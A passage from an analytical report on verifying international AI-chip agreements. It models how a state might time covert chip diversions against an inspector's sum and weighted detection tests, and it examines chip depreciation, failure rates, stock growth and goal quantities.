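σ_T² − σ_I²(1 − r)²/r

If r = 0.7 and the yearly count has a standard error of 2,000 chips, this becomes negative once the error in the yearly flow falls below about 720 chips. A negative value would mean that the state puts chips back. A state that can't do so takes nothing in those years and chooses the best pattern for the others. The matching test gives the empty years more weight than **w** does, so shifting some of the diversion into them would only make detection more likely, and there is still a saddle point. All the examples below have positive entries.

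### When early chips are worth more

Take the errors of the five-year example, without a repeated error, and let the value of a chip at removal fall by 30% a year. For a target worth 20,000 first-year chips, the best pattern is:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a chip | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Share of the chips removed | 47% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Chips removed | 12,900 | 5,400 | 3,800 | 2,600 | 2,500 |

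The state now takes almost half of the chips in the first year. It also has to take about 27,000 instead of 20,000, because each chip it leaves for later must be replaced by more than one. This helps the inspector, whose weighted test detects the removal with a probability of over 99%, compared with 86% when chips keep their value. But if late detection carries a penalty, as in the two-period game, taking the largest batch at the start is inconvenient for the inspector.

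An inspector who ignored the falling value and ran the plain sum test would do no worse than before. The state's best reply would be to take all 20,000 chips in the first year, and the chance of detection would be 86%. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the inspector used the falling weights but chips kept their value, the state could take 20,000 in the last year, when each missing chip counts for only a quarter, and the chance of detection would drop to 27%.

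### How fast do chips lose value?

A fall of 30% a year is close to what prices for new chips imply. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. The cost of replacing a given amount of computing power therefore falls by about a third each year. But performance per dollar barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

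Depreciation estimates based on resale value are higher. Channels TV (2025) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, as saying that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value in three to four years. That is 38% to 54% a year. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, although the large cloud companies write it off over five or six.

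According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, however, the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand exceeded supply. Old chips can evidently gain value when new ones are scarce, and an agreement that restricted production might make new chips scarce for years.

A state that is not trying to make money might ignore all of these prices, but it would still care about electricity if it had to hide its consumption. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that each generation of chips delivers more computing per watt, so a data centre with limited power may do better to replace old chips that still work. This is especially true of a secret site that must keep its power use low.

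Chips have stayed in use for the largest training runs longer than the resale figures suggest. In Epoch AI's data, the median time from a chip's release to the last known frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, but this covers only five designs, which range from 2.3 to 4.5 years. A pause would stop such runs and might slow this kind of obsolescence.

### The weights depend on what the state wants

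A chip's market value on the day the state takes it is the right measure for a state that would otherwise buy the same computing power elsewhere. States with other aims would weight chips differently, and some of those aims reverse the prediction.

Suppose the state wants as much computation as possible by the end of the fifth year and starts using each chip immediately. If it takes chips at the start of each year, a first-year chip runs for five years and a fifth-year chip for one. The weights therefore fall from 1 to 0.2 even if no better chip appears.

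As software improves, having a chip early adds little, because most of the useful work comes late. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an hour of computing in the fifth year would achieve as much as 81 hours in the first.

A state might also store the chips as a reserve for the end of the agreement. A given chip model is then worth the same whenever the state took it, but later removals can include better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that performance per chip doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 35% a year. With that growth, the weights rise over time.

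The shares below use the same measurement errors for every aim:

| What the state wants | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number of chips, whatever the year | 25% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 25% |
| Most computation by the end of year 5 | 43% | 23% | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| The same, with software improving threefold a year | 28% | 19% | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| Most computing power in reserve after year 5 | 11% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 44% |

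The last row assumes that chips improve steadily, but performance jumps with each new generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says its Rubin chip has 3.5 times the training performance of Blackwell. If chips achieve gains like this in practice, a state building a reserve should wait to divert chips until the new generation has reached its declared data centres.

The plain sum test does less well against such a state. With a target worth 20,000 first-year chips, the state could take about 6,000 of the much better fifth-year chips, and the sum test would detect the loss with a probability of 21%. Even the matching weighted test would detect it with a probability of only 34%. An inspector who doesn't know the state's aim can still justify using the plain sum, because it lowers the detection probability by 13 or 14 percentage points in each of these cases, while using falling weights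 when chips keep their value lowers it by 59.

### Breakdowns

Wear shifts the weights in the same direction as better models do. Channels TV cites a study by Meta that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, if a state runs its removed chips continuously and cannot repair them, about a third of those taken in the first year will have failed four years later. Chips kept switched off should last longer.

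Other evidence on service life is hard to compare. Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* for a useful life of one to three years, but the physical part of this estimate relies on an unnamed Google architect's view that heavily used chips survive one or two years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records from Titan, an older American supercomputer. Over the period of the records, 4,220 of its 19,319 graphics processors (about 22%) had at least one failure of the two types studied. Many of these failures were memory errors, which do not necessarily require scrapping the processor.

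The spread in these figures matters more to the inspector than to the state. In the five-year example, a repeated error of 0.3 percentage points undermined the sum test. If the true rate is around 9%, that error is only one-thirtieth of the rate, and none of these figures is nearly that precise. This strengthens the case for checking scrapped chips individually.

A hidden cluster also needs spare chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that large systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures. To keep 20,000 chips running, a state would want 21,000 to 24,000.

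### When the stock and its errors grow

The analysis so far assumes that measurement errors stay the same from year to year, but they would probably rise if the declared stock grew. When the errors of different years are independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal, and the number of chips taken in year t is proportional to wₜσₜ², the weight multiplied by the error variance. A state therefore takes more chips early if their value falls faster than the error variance rises, and more chips late if the variance rises faster.

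If the value again falls by 30% a year while the standard deviation of the yearly difference grows by 40%, the variance grows by a factor of 1.96 and the product by 0.7 × 1.96, or about 1.37. The shares become 10, 13, 18, 25 and 34%. The state takes more chips every year, but each is worth less, so the computing power it gains falls only slightly, from 22% of the target in the first year to 18% in the last.

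With a 30% fall in value, error growth of only 20% a year is enough to make the shares equal, because the variance grows with the square of the standard deviation. Errors common to neighbouring years shift the shares further towards the end. If every count and flow error grows by 40% a year from the values in the five-year example, the shares are 12, 11, 14, 20 and 43%.

If the inspector draws the same number of chips each year to estimate mismatches, the standard error rises in proportion to the stock. If the sample grows in proportion to the stock, the error rises only with the square root of the stock. An error that grows by about 40% a year could therefore mean that the stock grows by 40% and the sample is fixed, or that both double.

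The world's stock has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Part of that growth came from better chips, but counting errors depend on their number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* put the yearly improvement in chips at a factor of 1.35, which suggests that the number of chips rose by a factor of about 2.2. With a proportional sample, the counting error would then grow by roughly 50% a year. These are global figures, and one state's stock may grow more slowly. But at anything near this pace, the error grows faster than the chips lose value, so late removal is the better plan.

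Falling chip values and a growing stock both depend on the supply of new chips. If production of better chips stopped, the declared stock would stop growing and existing chips would be unlikely to become obsolete, so the state would return to near the unweighted pattern. If production continued freely, values would fall but the inspector's errors would also rise. Early removal for fear of obsolescence is therefore most plausible when the state's own stock is frozen while chips elsewhere keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only two of which include caps on chip production.

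A full count with authenticated serial numbers would make most of this irrelevant, since the errors would stay small however large the stock became.

### How many chips would matter?

The formulas require a value for C, and nobody has a figure for chips comparable to 8 kg of plutonium. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on the computation used in a training run, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 20,000 H100s in the example could reach the lowest limit in about 14 hours but would need about 19 months to reach the highest, so the same removal might defeat one treaty but be a minor breach of another.

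Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the declared stock grows tenfold, 20,000 missing chips are no less dangerous, but they can be much harder to notice.

The state's purpose affects how much it diverts as well as when. A government that intends to break openly with the agreement has little need to divert anything, because it can seize the declared chips on its own territory. In the example, a hidden 20,000 would add only 2% to its million. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in existence could make such a breakout quick. Secretly removing chips makes more sense for a state that wants to train AI systems while appearing to comply, or one that fears others will disable its declared sites once it breaks the agreement. The first state needs enough chips for useful work now, while the second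 needs a reserve and might be willing to wait.

Removed chips are also worth nothing if the state can't run them unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and need cooling equipment that stands out on a building of that size. In a test they report, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container.

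A state could therefore divide 20,000 chips among twenty sites, but the connections between the chips would be slower and more people could reveal the secret. Data centres also contain many specialised parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that suppliers' records might give a site away. These drawbacks violate the weighted model's assumption that every chip taken in the same year adds the same amount. The first thousand chips may be easy to use in secret and the next twenty thousand very hard, or a small number may be useless until the state has enough for a training run.

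### Should inspectors use a fixed goal quantity anyway?

There are good practical reasons to do so. Inspectors need some number to decide how large their samples should be and how many visits to make. Governments can negotiate a number more easily than a theory of what a rival wants chips for. The nuclear figures include allowances for processing losses, so they are not pure physics either. Neither the sum test nor its weighted version depends on the size of the target, which limits the damage the choice can do.

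A fixed number of chips could do more as software improved. If software kept improving threefold a year, about 250 chips in the fifth year could do what 20,000 did in the first. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly for this reason, and successful restrictions would slow the decline in the number of chips needed. Without them, an inspectorate that kept lowering its goal quantity would soon reach amounts too small to detect with a balance that has errors of several thousand chips. With the errors of the five-year example, a loss of 250 chips raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only 5.4%.

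Counting in H100-equivalents would account for better hardware but not for better software. Reviewing the goal quantity every year could account for both, but a state that knew the next review would lower it could try to finish its removals before inspectors increased their samples.

An inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by publishing how large a loss it can detect. With the errors of the five-year example and a 5% false alarm probability, the sum test has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 24,000 chips and a 50% chance of detecting a loss of 12,000. Governments could compare these figures with the latest estimate of what hidden clusters of those sizes can do, and pay for more accurate counts if they were worried.
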